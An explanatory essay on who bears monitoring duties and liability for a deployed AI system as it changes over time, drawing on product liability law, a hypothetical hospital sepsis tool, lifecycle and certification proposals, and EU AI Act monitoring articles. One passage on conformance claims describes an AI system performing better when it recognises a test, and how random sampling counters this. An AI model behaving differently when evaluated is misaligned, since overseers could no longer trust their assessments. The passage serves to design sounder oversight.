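# Who is responsible for a deployed AI system as time passes: monitoring duties, repair deadlines and shifting liability

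## Why responsibility fixed at launch fits changing systems badly

Lifecycle responsibility is the idea that duties for an AI system, and liability for harm it causes, should continue throughout its working life and shift when the system changes. Product liability law has mostly relied on a single date, the day a product left its maker. That made sense for products like kettles and trucks, but an AI system's behaviour can change within months, even if the organisation using it has changed nothing.

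Three parties matter. The developer builds the system and can change the model inside it. European statutes call the developer the provider or the manufacturer. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank, a school or a hospital. The injured person often has no contract with the developer and may not know that an AI system was involved.

### Negligence, strict liability and shared liability

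Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same position. The claimant has to show, as more likely than not, that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused an injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies this test to both sides of a deployment. Developers answer for careless design, testing and maintenance, and users answer for careless use of a system someone else trained. A developer could not defend itself by saying it didn't know about a commonly used technique, though no court would expect it to have adopted research published only a month earlier.

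Under strict liability, a producer can be liable even if it took care. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made producers liable for damage caused by defects in their products, even if the victim cannot show fault. The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. American courts had moved the same way somewhat earlier. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, ties the move to mass production. Judges reasoned that the manufacturer is in the best position to test, that it can spread the loss over all its buyers through insurance or price, and that a consumer can hardly prove what went wrong on an assembly line. However, both Sharkey and Choi describe American courts as having since drifted back towards reasonableness, and by Sharkey's account the strict test survives mainly for products that depart from their intended design. Most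 complaints about an AI model would probably concern the design itself, where the test is softer.

Joint and several liability applies when two or more parties are liable for the same damage. The injured person can recover the whole loss from any one of them, and whoever pays can pursue the others for their shares. If one defendant is bankrupt, its share falls on the other defendants rather than the victim. The 1985 directive contains this rule.

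English law can put a hospital in a similar position for a different reason. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic AI tool. The solicitors Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report in *New tech old law part 2* that the trust could not escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool, but would probably seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. This is because the trust's duty to the patient is "non-delegable", meaning that the trust keeps it even when it outsources the work. Such duties are rare, so a bank or an employer could not assume the same result.

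### The time-of-sale rule

Courts traditionally judge whether a product was defective as of the moment it was supplied. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, reprints the American versions of this rule from the Restatements, which are influential but non-binding summaries of the law. Under the 1965 text, strict liability applies only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". Under the 1998 text, a product is defective if it had the fault "at the time of sale or distribution". The European directive of 1985 similarly lets a producer escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or arose later.

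A truck case from the same casebook shows how the rule works. In June 1999 Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a three-month-old Ford pickup in Austin, Texas, and hit two parked cars. The rear axle assembly had come apart. Ledesma argued that the axle failed and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash broke the axle. The trial judge asked the jurors whether there was a manufacturing defect in the truck "at the time it left Ford's possession". They sided with Ledesma, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the instructions had not required jurors to find that the truck deviated from Ford's own specifications. The dispute was hard, but it concerned a fixed object, so experts could examine the parts, compare them with the drawings and infer their condition on the day of sale.

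The rule also matched responsibility to control. Once the truck had left the dealer, Ford no longer had access to it, while the owner could overload it, neglect it or take it to a bad mechanic. The Council of the European Communities added in the preamble to its directive that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold a producer liable for an unlimited time.

Neither reason carries over well to software that the developer keeps running. Choi contrasts the traditional product, "final once released", with AI that teams of people continually manage and service behind the scenes, and doubts whether such AI is a "product" at all. Peck (2022), writing about connected goods in general in *Products Liability Revolution*, says that such a product "never actually leaves its maker's remote but ever-present hands". The evidence is also less stable, because after an update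 the version that did the harm may exist only on the developer's servers, if at all.

The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025), which opened a review of the law in England and Wales, says that because courts assess a defect as of the time of supply, defects may emerge later in AI products "for which no claims are available". The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open from October 2026 to 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products and to clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply. The European Union has already replaced its product liability directive for products marketed after 9 December 2026. The new directive covers software and addresses safety-relevant updates. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, concludes from this that assessment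 "cannot stop at initial delivery".

Some lawyers think the older doctrine is more flexible than this suggests. Sharkey points to the 1998 Restatement, under which a seller must warn customers after a sale once it knows or should know of a substantial risk. Sharkey also cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of bare-metal turbines could be liable for failing to warn of the danger from asbestos parts that others added later. So American manufacturers do have some duties after the sale. But a duty to warn is narrower than a duty to repair, and it does not settle whether a system that was sound at first can count as defective six months later. The trade magazine CLM expects claimants to argue that the manufacturer should have monitored its system and stepped in, and defendants to reply that the product was not defective when sold.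 It says that both arguments have merit and that courts have no clear framework for choosing between them.

A court might keep the rule that fixes responsibility at launch by treating every update as a new supply. That would deal with changes the developer makes but do little about changes with other causes.

### Four ways a system's behaviour changes

A behavioural change is a lasting difference between how a system behaves now and how it behaved at its last assessment, whatever the cause. The causes fall into four groups, and some parties have more control over them than others.

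The simplest way a deployed system changes is through an update by its developer. Many deployers send requests over the internet to a model that the developer hosts under a fixed name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, uses "product drift" to mean that the developer replaces or removes the model behind that name. The terms of use typically allow this. Some changes are unannounced, so a deployer may find out only from its own results. The developer announces others in online documentation that it can rewrite at any time. The developer controls what changes and when, and usually whether anyone can go back to the older version.

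Deployers change systems too. They rewrite the prompts (the standing instructions sent to a language model with each request), connect new tools, or change the documents the model searches for answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that edits to prompts and documents can change behaviour with no visible change to the code of the product around the model. In older kinds of AI, a single setting can matter as much. The second version of a sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a hospital record software company, was in use at 731 US hospitals in August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested that version at four health systems, after it had been tuned on each site's past patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14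 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore get very different results. The deployer makes these choices, within whatever limits the developer sets.

Some systems keep learning after deployment, either by adjusting their internal parameters from new data or by training further on exchanges with users. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats such learning as a possible "substantial modification", a change large enough that the law treats whoever made it as the maker of the system. The developer decides that the system will learn and within what limits, but the deployer and its users supply the data, and nobody chooses the particular change that results. The change can also be hard to establish afterwards, because without records that let someone replay what an AI agent did and stored, the developer cannot tell a real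 shift from random variation.

Finally, the patient population can change while the software stays the same. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* offers the changed mix of patients as a possible cause, but notes that even accurate alerts disrupt a hospital that is short of resources. Slower shifts do damage too. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. Nobody controls who falls ill, but the deployer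 is likely to see the shift first and may need the developer to retrain the model.

Several causes of change can act at once. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a triage system in a hospital emergency department. A respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the developer retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints. Meanwhile, the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the developer's direct oversight. Accuracy holds steady, but the explanations that clinicians rely on when they talk to families become useless. The developer insists that it is the same system, while many of the clinicians say it is not and want a full reassessment. A court that looked only at the day of supply would miss all these changes, because the system worked well then.

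### A hospital example, and the scheme in outline

In a hypothetical example, a hospital subscribes to a tool that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer hosts the tool on its own servers. At launch, the tool misses 1% of patients who have sepsis. After the developer installs an update, it misses 2%. If the hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year, the number missed rises from ten to twenty. Real tools can miss far more. Epic's model missed 40% of cases at the thresholds Wong and colleagues used to compare sites.

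Suppose one of the twenty suffers lasting injury because treatment began late. The time-of-sale rule is an obstacle to a strict liability claim against the developer, because the version the hospital first received missed only 1%. In negligence, the patient could ask whether the developer tested the update properly and whether the hospital monitored it, but would also have to prove causation. If the update simply added ten missed patients to the ten whom the old version would have missed anyway, the chance that it caused this patient to be missed is exactly half. The civil standard requires more than half, so the statistics alone would not be enough. Running the old version on the patient's records might settle the question. Epic's first model kept scoring patients silently in the background at the four sites in the study, so such a comparison is feasible if someone has kept the old version.

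A lifecycle scheme replaces the single date with a sequence of steps. For the hospital it would run roughly as follows:

1. Monitor: the hospital and the developer systematically collect and review evidence of how the tool behaves in use, for instance by checking confirmed sepsis diagnoses against earlier flags.
2. Detect: they compare the present miss rate with the rate at the last assessment, and judge whether the rise is more than chance.
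3. Give notice: whoever finds the change tells the other party. Legally, notice dates from the moment a party knows, or should have known, of a harmful change.
4. Contain: the developer rolls back the update, or the hospital restricts or suspends the tool, to limit harm in the meantime.
5. Repair: the developer has a set period after notice, the repair window, in which to correct the change.
6. Transfer liability: if the window lapses without a repair and the hospital carries on using the tool, the hospital becomes liable for harm that the developer would otherwise have answered for.

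The sixth step can seem perverse because the hospital pays when the developer fails to make the repair. The argument for it is that the hospital by then knows the tool misses twice as many patients as before, and can switch it off. But the hospital cannot repair a model it does not hold, and it may have nothing better to replace the tool with. A complete transfer of liability would also leave the patient with only one party to sue, while joint and several liability could offer two.

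## Proposals to reassess responsibility throughout a system's life

Lawyers and engineers have separately proposed most parts of the six-step scheme for the hospital, including a duty to monitor a system after launch, liability for failing to act on a known problem, and approvals that lapse when the system changes or a date passes. No one seems to have proposed the whole scheme, and none of these proposals links a repair window to a transfer of liability. The parts fit together imperfectly because the legal writers mostly wanted injured people to have someone to sue, while the engineers wanted to know whether a system still meets the standard it once passed.

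### Tracing harm back to human choices

The broadest recent account comes from a communication scholar. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that every machine-learning system starts from a goal that some person chose, and that people go on making choices about the system until it is in use and afterwards. Liability should follow those choices. The article, which appeared in the journal PNAS at the end of October, sorts them into five layers:

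- Layer 0, the objective function: investors and developers decide what the system should optimise.
- Layer 1, training and alignment: the developer selects the data and the architecture, and shapes the model's behaviour with human feedback.
- Layer 2, deployment: the deployer picks the application, the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
- Layer 3, user interaction: users write their own prompts, sometimes with misuse in mind.
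- Layer 4, duty of care: someone watches for harm in use and corrects it.

A court would then ask about attribution, causation and apportionment for each layer. Attribution concerns whether the party chose the conduct and how specific its intention was. Causation concerns whether that choice led to the harm and whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. Apportionment concerns the party's share of the total. Where the contributions cannot be separated, Hilbert falls back on joint and several liability. These questions are not new, which Hilbert counts as a strength because courts already know how to answer them.

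Specific intentions bring more responsibility than vague ones. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chose the die, though not the number that came up, so it is responsible for the risks it knew or should have known about. A clear warning about a rare, dangerous run of numbers could shift some responsibility to the person who keeps rolling.

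In the hospital example, the update that doubled the miss rate is a new choice by the developer at Layer 1, and the hospital's alert threshold belongs to Layer 2. Identifying these choices is more informative than asking what the tool was like on the day it was supplied. A change in the mix of patients is harder to assess, because nobody at Layers 0 to 3 has done anything new. Anyone responsible for the extra missed cases would be responsible for failing to notice or respond, which falls under Layer 4.

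Layer 4 is the least settled part of Hilbert's account. The table assigns it to end users, consumers and operators, but the text describes each party's obligation to monitor and respond. Hilbert also argues that companies which release models to learn from public use owe a strong duty of care afterwards, including quick compensation for people who are hurt. A hospital using a sepsis tool hosted by its developer would be solely responsible for this layer under the table, but would share responsibility with the developer under the text.

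Two of the four gaps Hilbert lists in existing law concern time, and one of these is the time-of-sale rule. Hilbert would let liability follow later modifications, so a company that removes the guardrails from someone else's model would take on more of it and the developer would keep less. The deployer's modification triggers this shift, rather than a failure by the developer to make a repair.

The other gap is that lawsuits take years. Meanwhile, Hilbert calculates from OpenAI's estimates that ChatGPT handles about two million messages a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can test models but cannot order a recall. Hilbert therefore wants a specialist regulator, modelled partly on the US Food and Drug Administration, with the power to act before harm occurs.

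Such a regulator would need to assess systems more than once. On a child-safety benchmark that Hilbert cites, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 90% for handling emotional grooming and manipulation, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Hilbert takes the wide range of scores across models as evidence that safety is a business choice. The drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 suggests that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

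Hilbert sets no repair deadline. The closest the article comes is its use of *Boston v. Athearn* (2014), a US cyberbullying case from which Hilbert draws a continuing duty on parents to supervise once they have notice of a child's harmful conduct online. Hilbert applies the same principle to companies and their AI agents. This supports the scheme's notice step but does not establish how long a company has to make a repair. Hilbert discloses having given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and defence lawyers would probably dispute how ready the existing law is.

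### Duties for each stage of the lifecycle

An older proposal, Ulgen's *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, which began as a conference paper in 2020, focuses more on what people should do before anyone sues. It separates "historic responsibility", which concerns who must answer for a past harm, from "prospective responsibility", which covers duties set in advance. One such duty is to build in a safe default, so that a system shuts down if it loses its connection.

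Ulgen combines two models of liability. Under the precautionary model, the law restricts or forbids a use that could do serious harm, even if the science is uncertain. Under strict liability, those who profit from a system pay for the harm it does. Ulgen suggests that legislators could limit strict liability to systems that operate in public spaces and can do significant harm, such as self-driving cars and drones, to keep manufacturers from leaving the market. Strict liability might then not cover a sepsis tool on a hospital's computers.

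The duties apply before, during and after use, but most concern information and rights. People should know that an AI system is involved, be able to opt out, and have some means of redress afterwards. Ulgen says little about updates but quotes a professional code from the Association for Computing Machinery that is more direct. Under that code, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

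Ulgen's discussion of omissions is the most useful part of the article for the repair step. Negligence law does not usually hold people liable for failing to act unless they created the danger, took on responsibility for someone's welfare or hold a position of responsibility. Ulgen argues that this reflects a policy of protecting individual freedom, and that inaction can cause harm as much as action can. If legislators imposed duties to act on the people who build and run AI systems, a court could treat a failure to act as the legal cause of an injury. A developer that left a faulty update in place for six months would then be liable for leaving it there, even if it had tested the update with reasonable care. Ulgen does not say how long the inaction must last.

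Judging people stage by stage risks hindsight bias, since a problem that is obvious in the sixth month may have been invisible at launch. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) partly addresses this by dividing the lifecycle into design, deployment, operation and the wider ecosystem, and tying the obligations at each stage to the information available then. The developer of a sepsis model would not be held responsible at the design stage for not anticipating a later pandemic, but once alerts and diagnoses started to diverge, whoever had those figures would have to act on them.

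Reassessing responsibility only works if someone keeps records. *Physical AI* recommends that the documentation for each change name the person who approved it, the assumptions that person reconsidered and the evidence for continuing to operate. In a robot, for instance, a new model and a higher permitted speed can undermine different parts of the safety case. The monograph also cautions that such engineering duties do not by themselves determine legal liability.

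Another approach keeps both the developer and the deployer liable throughout the system's life. Ulgen mentions joint and several liability as a way to spread a loss over several people or companies. For systems that many companies built together, Hilbert would borrow from the US rules on cleaning up contaminated land, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, defines a "value chain" that includes developers, distributors and deployers but excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote from the harm.

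Joint liability is simpler for the patient than a transfer of liability, because the patient need not find out whether a repair window had closed or which company closed it. But joint liability alone does not assign the repair to either company, so each may wait for the other. A legislator could combine the two ideas by keeping both companies liable to the patient and using the repair deadline only to divide the compensation between them.

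### Approvals that expire

The engineering proposals start from the approval itself. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes to replace the one-off certificate with a "conformance claim": a statement that a system fails less often than a set rate, in a stated mix of situations, until a stated end. The claim has these elements:

- a frozen configuration, covering the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, with a digital fingerprint that changes if any of them does
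- the mix of situations in which the deployer expects to use the system
- the maximum failure rate
- two statistical levels, one for the initial test and one for the monitoring that follows
- a horizon, which is the number of cases the claim covers
- a fallback, such as human staff, that takes over when the claim ends
- the range of operating policies that the claim permits.

The claim ends when monitoring raises an alarm, when the configuration in use differs from the frozen one, or when the claim expires. An update by the developer or a new prompt from the deployer creates a configuration mismatch. A shift in the patient population does not change the configuration, so only the alarm can detect it. Expiry limits how long a change can continue if both the alarm and the configuration check miss it.

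In the initial test, a system that fails at rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. To certify a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough trials that a system failing 1% of the time would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the tester needs at least 299 trials, or 473 if one fails. Stricter limits require many more trials. For a run without failures, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems over time, gives 29 trials for a limit of 10% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%.

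For the hospital, each trial is a patient with confirmed sepsis. At 1,000 such patients a year, 299 trials would take about 16 weeks and 2,995 would take three years. Even a tool with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. The tool in the example, which missed exactly 1% at launch, would fail 95% of the time. A larger sample with a few permitted misses would fail fewer good tools, but the hospital would have to wait longer for the result.

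A hospital could also cheat by misstating its mix of patients. Suppose that 80% of its sepsis patients come through the emergency department, where the tool misses 0.5%, and 20% are on the wards, where it misses 3%. The overall miss rate is 1%. If the hospital declares a mix of 95% and 5%, the expected miss rate in a test drawn from that mix falls to about 0.6%, although the tool hasn't changed. deVadoss proposes that the regulator compare the declared mix with the real one and impose a penalty that grows with the square of the gap. The hospital would still gain from a small distortion, because the benefit grows in proportion to the gap while the penalty starts out tiny, but it would lose from a large one. In deVadoss's simulation of 500 deployments, 46% of those whose true failure rate was too high won certification when there was no penalty, compared with 0.2% when the weight on the penalty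 was ten times the value of being certified.

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. To prevent this, deVadoss proposes drawing the test cases at random from real traffic and committing to the selection, in encrypted form, before the first case arrives. In one calculation, a system has a true failure rate of 6%, above the limit of 5%, but fails 60% less often when it recognises a test. It is certified 74% of the time if it recognises every test, compared with 0.2% under deVadoss's method.

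Small groups of patients are a harder problem. Suppose a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases would have an 85% chance of certifying that the system fails less than 5% of the time. Giving the small group its own guarantee would take a random sample of 31,200 cases, or about 31 years of sepsis patients at the example hospital. An auditor could seek out patients from that group instead, but would first have to decide which group to check. All of deVadoss's figures come from calculations and simulations, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a real system.

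deVadoss also explains how an expired claim could matter in court. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety rule counts as negligence if the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. If regulators required conformance claims, a hospital that kept using a tool after its claim had expired, or after an alarm, would be in breach without any debate about what a reasonable hospital would do. The patient would still have to prove causation. deVadoss compares the claim to an American airworthiness certificate, which stays in force only while the owner maintains the aircraft according to the rules.

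This is probably the closest of the proposals to the sixth step of the scheme, but it adds the deployer's liability without removing the developer's. It could also be unfair to the hospital. After an unannounced update, the configuration no longer matches and the claim ends, but the hospital can't check for this because it has no copy of the model from which to compute a fingerprint. deVadoss suggests that the platform running the system should do the check, but for a hosted tool, that may be the same company that made the change.

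Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a developer must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before marketing it, and again after a substantial modification. The Act also requires monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents, but deVadoss objects that it does not state how confident anyone should be in the result of a conformity assessment or how long that result holds. The second objection is slightly overstated, since Article 44 limits certificates from outside assessors to four or five years. However, many high-risk systems need only a self-assessment and never receive such a certificate.

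*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) goes further and proposes making the approval a licence. An assessor would score each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The deployment would have to reach the threshold on all five, so that high accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. A successful applicant would receive a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, and a hospital or an insurer could look up the certificate. The authorities could revoke it after a serious incident, if the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, if the system changed beyond its approved scope, or if regulators raised the thresholds.

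Saparning's licence would have more force than a conformance claim, but its measurements are much less precise. The paper defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet it would approve systems that score at or above the threshold, so the formula makes sense only if the scale is reversed. The score for effects on third parties is supposed to cover both discrimination and job losses, and it is hard to see what test could measure both on one scale. The paper is a single author's blueprint, and there is no evidence yet that a regulator could run such a licensing scheme.

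Liability could also depend directly on an expiring certificate. Ulgen describes an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Scherer, under which manufacturers and operators of certified AI systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would be strictly liable. If the certificate had an end date, strict liability would begin the day it lapsed. Liability would then change over time, but for the developer and the deployer together.

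### Calendar, event or expiry

One objection to reassessing responsibility over time is that companies need to know in advance what they could be liable for. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, argues that organisations should allocate accountability before deployment instead of reconstructing it after an incident. It recommends a table naming who is responsible for tasks such as validation, daily operation, incident response and redress for users.

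A lifecycle scheme can partly meet this objection. An aircraft owner does not know when a part will wear out, but does know who must replace it and what happens to the aircraft's certificate if it is not replaced. Similarly, a hospital and a developer can agree at the start on what will trigger a reassessment and what will follow from it, even though neither knows when that will happen. How much certainty this gives them depends on the trigger.

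| Trigger | What starts the reassessment | If nobody acts | What the parties know in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date in the review plan | The system keeps running | The date of the review |
| Event | An update, an incident or an alarm | The system may keep running, depending on the rule | What counts as an event, if the definition is clear |
| Expiry | The end of the approval | Permission to operate lapses | The date and the consequence |

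Reviews on a fixed schedule are easy to plan for, but harm can accumulate between them. If the harmful update arrives the day after an annual review, the hospital misses ten extra patients before the next one. Srivastava suggests that approvals should last at most 90 days for the riskiest uses and 180 or 365 days for others. With a 90-day limit, the hospital would miss two or three extra patients. Srivastava offers these periods as illustrations and has not tested them.

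A short approval period may also be too brief to collect enough cases for certification. In 90 days the hospital sees about 250 patients with sepsis, but it needs 299 cases without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. It could run the tool on stored records or pool its cases with those of other hospitals. But alert thresholds differed so much between Wong and colleagues' sites that results from elsewhere may not carry over. For rare harms, a short approval may therefore have to rely on evidence from before the approval began.

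An event trigger avoids most of the waiting if someone notices the event. If the hospital learns of an update and tests it before switching over, it need not miss any extra patients. Gradual or silent changes are much harder to catch. In deVadoss's simulations, when the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitoring raised an alarm every time, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose from 2% to 8%, the alarm came within 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs. The hospital's rise from 1% to 2% is even smaller, and the hospital takes a year to see 1,000 cases.

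The parties also need to agree on what counts as an event. For deVadoss, any change to the configuration counts. This rule is predictable, but a hospital would lose its approval for correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt. Srivastava lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on and how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires a retest, and a small patch requires a person to check whether the evidence still holds. In the meantime, the evidence can support the existing approval until a stated deadline for the retest. The repair step needs the same kind of deadline, but this one applies only to testing. Srivastava admits that the rules do not cover a long series of small patches, which could add up to a large change without causing a retest.

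Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, a deployer does not make a "substantial alteration" by configuring a model within the limits contemplated in the developer's documentation. Neither does someone who makes a modification that the developer knew or should have known the model's release would enable. This narrows the substantial-change defence, so the developer would tend to stay liable after ordinary configuration. Deployers could tell roughly from the documentation whether a change would count as substantial. But the developer writes the documentation, so it has a reason to describe the permitted uses narrowly, and only a court can decide what the developer "should have known".

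Expiry answers the objection best, because both the date and the consequence are known from the start. Saparning's version loses much of this advantage because it lets regulators revoke a certificate when they change the thresholds. A hospital could lose its permission overnight even though its tool, patients and results had not changed. Saparning wants this power so that regulators can respond when companies learn to game the tests. Applying new thresholds at the next renewal and keeping immediate revocation for emergencies would be less disruptive, since withdrawing a useful tool has its own drawbacks.

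The triggers can also be combined. Srivastava's framework requires a review when the evidence reaches the end of its period or when a component it depends on changes, whichever comes first. For the hospital, that would mean a test after each announced update and a fixed end date in case an update goes unannounced. The end date would also be a natural time to renegotiate who pays for what. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds in an economic model that the best liability rule may vary as the technology evolves, so the current split of liability may not suit a replacement tool.

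## Duties to monitor after deployment

A review date or an expiring approval limits how long a harmful change can last, but someone has to watch the system in use to catch the change sooner. The European Union's AI Act splits this monitoring between the developer and the deployer. American and German courts put most of it on the manufacturer, as part of the general duty to take reasonable care.

The Act's main monitoring duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The sepsis tool from the hospital example would probably fall under Annex I as a medical device. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation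 (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's unofficial consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the amended articles.

### What the developer must do

Article 72 requires the developer to run a monitoring system throughout the life of a high-risk system. The developer must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the developer must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The aim is to check that the system still complies with the Act's technical requirements and to find out quickly when it needs correcting.

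One of those requirements, in Article 15, gives monitoring a baseline. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and the developer must declare its accuracy in the instructions for use. If the developer of the sepsis tool declared a miss rate of 1%, monitoring that shows 2% is evidence of non-compliance. If it declared "below 3%", a rate of 2% would still match the declaration. Developers therefore have a reason to declare cautious figures, although hospitals that compare tools before buying push them to declare better ones.

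Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the developer writes its own monitoring plan. The article does not set how often to measure, how many cases to check or how much deterioration matters. The original Act required the Commission to impose a binding template by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Recital 41 of the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), justifies the change by the flexibility it gives developers. But two developers of similar tools could monitor quite different things, and a court would have no common standard to hold them to.

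Article 73 deals with individual events. The developer must report a "serious incident" to the authority of the member state where it happened. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The report is due as soon as the developer establishes that a causal link is at least reasonably likely. The outer limits run from the day the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

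- two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means one that harms people in several member states
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the developer must inform the authorities before starting. For example, it would have to tell them before retraining the faulty sepsis model to see what went wrong.

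The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks as one purpose of these reports. The reports are unlikely to reveal the change in the hospital example, because each extra missed patient looks like the ten the tool missed in an ordinary year, so nobody may connect the injury with the update. Under Article 73, developers of medical devices also report only breaches of fundamental-rights law, because device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. Developers therefore have to find a rise in the miss rate through their monitoring under Article 72.

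A developer that fails in these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Article 99 sets these fines for breaches of Article 16, which requires the developer to have a quality management system that includes monitoring and incident reporting. Article 99 does not list Articles 72 and 73 themselves. The fine does not go to the patient, and the Act creates no claim for damages, so a patient would have to sue under ordinary liability law and use the failure to monitor as evidence.

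### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the developer's instructions and, where relevant, pass information back to the developer. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes on them.

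If the hospital has "reason to consider" that using the tool as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the developer, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the hospital instead.

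Suspending the tool could do more harm than its fault. If it misses 2% of sepsis patients, staff working without it might miss more. Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains no exception for a tool that remains better than the alternative. However, the Act takes its notion of risk from EU product safety law, which counts only risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the intended use, so the hospital could argue that 2% is acceptable. It would have to decide quickly, and if it were wrong it could face the same maximum fine as the developer. Member states decide how far public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may owe little or nothing.

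The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs, as far as it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to detect slow changes. The example hospital treats about 500 sepsis patients in six months, so by the time it has seen enough cases to suspect a rise, it could have deleted the logs from before the update.

### When the duties begin

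Secondary sources give different dates for when these duties begin. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Articles 72 and 73. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says incident reporting starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

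The disagreement comes from how Article 113 sets the dates. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and for high-risk systems the amendment postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, so the deployer's duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on which annex covers the system. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which Article 113 does not postpone, so by the wording of the Act they have applied since 2 August 2026.

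However, they apply to almost nothing for now. Both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, in Section 1, do not yet apply. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Digital Policy Alert is right about the wording, but Latvijas Banka's dates are more useful to a company planning its compliance.

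The exemption may matter more than the delay. Recital 39 extends it to later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first reached the EU market in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years, even if a change in who applies for jobs made it much less accurate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The sepsis tool would be better covered in the meantime, because medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

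### The code for general-purpose models

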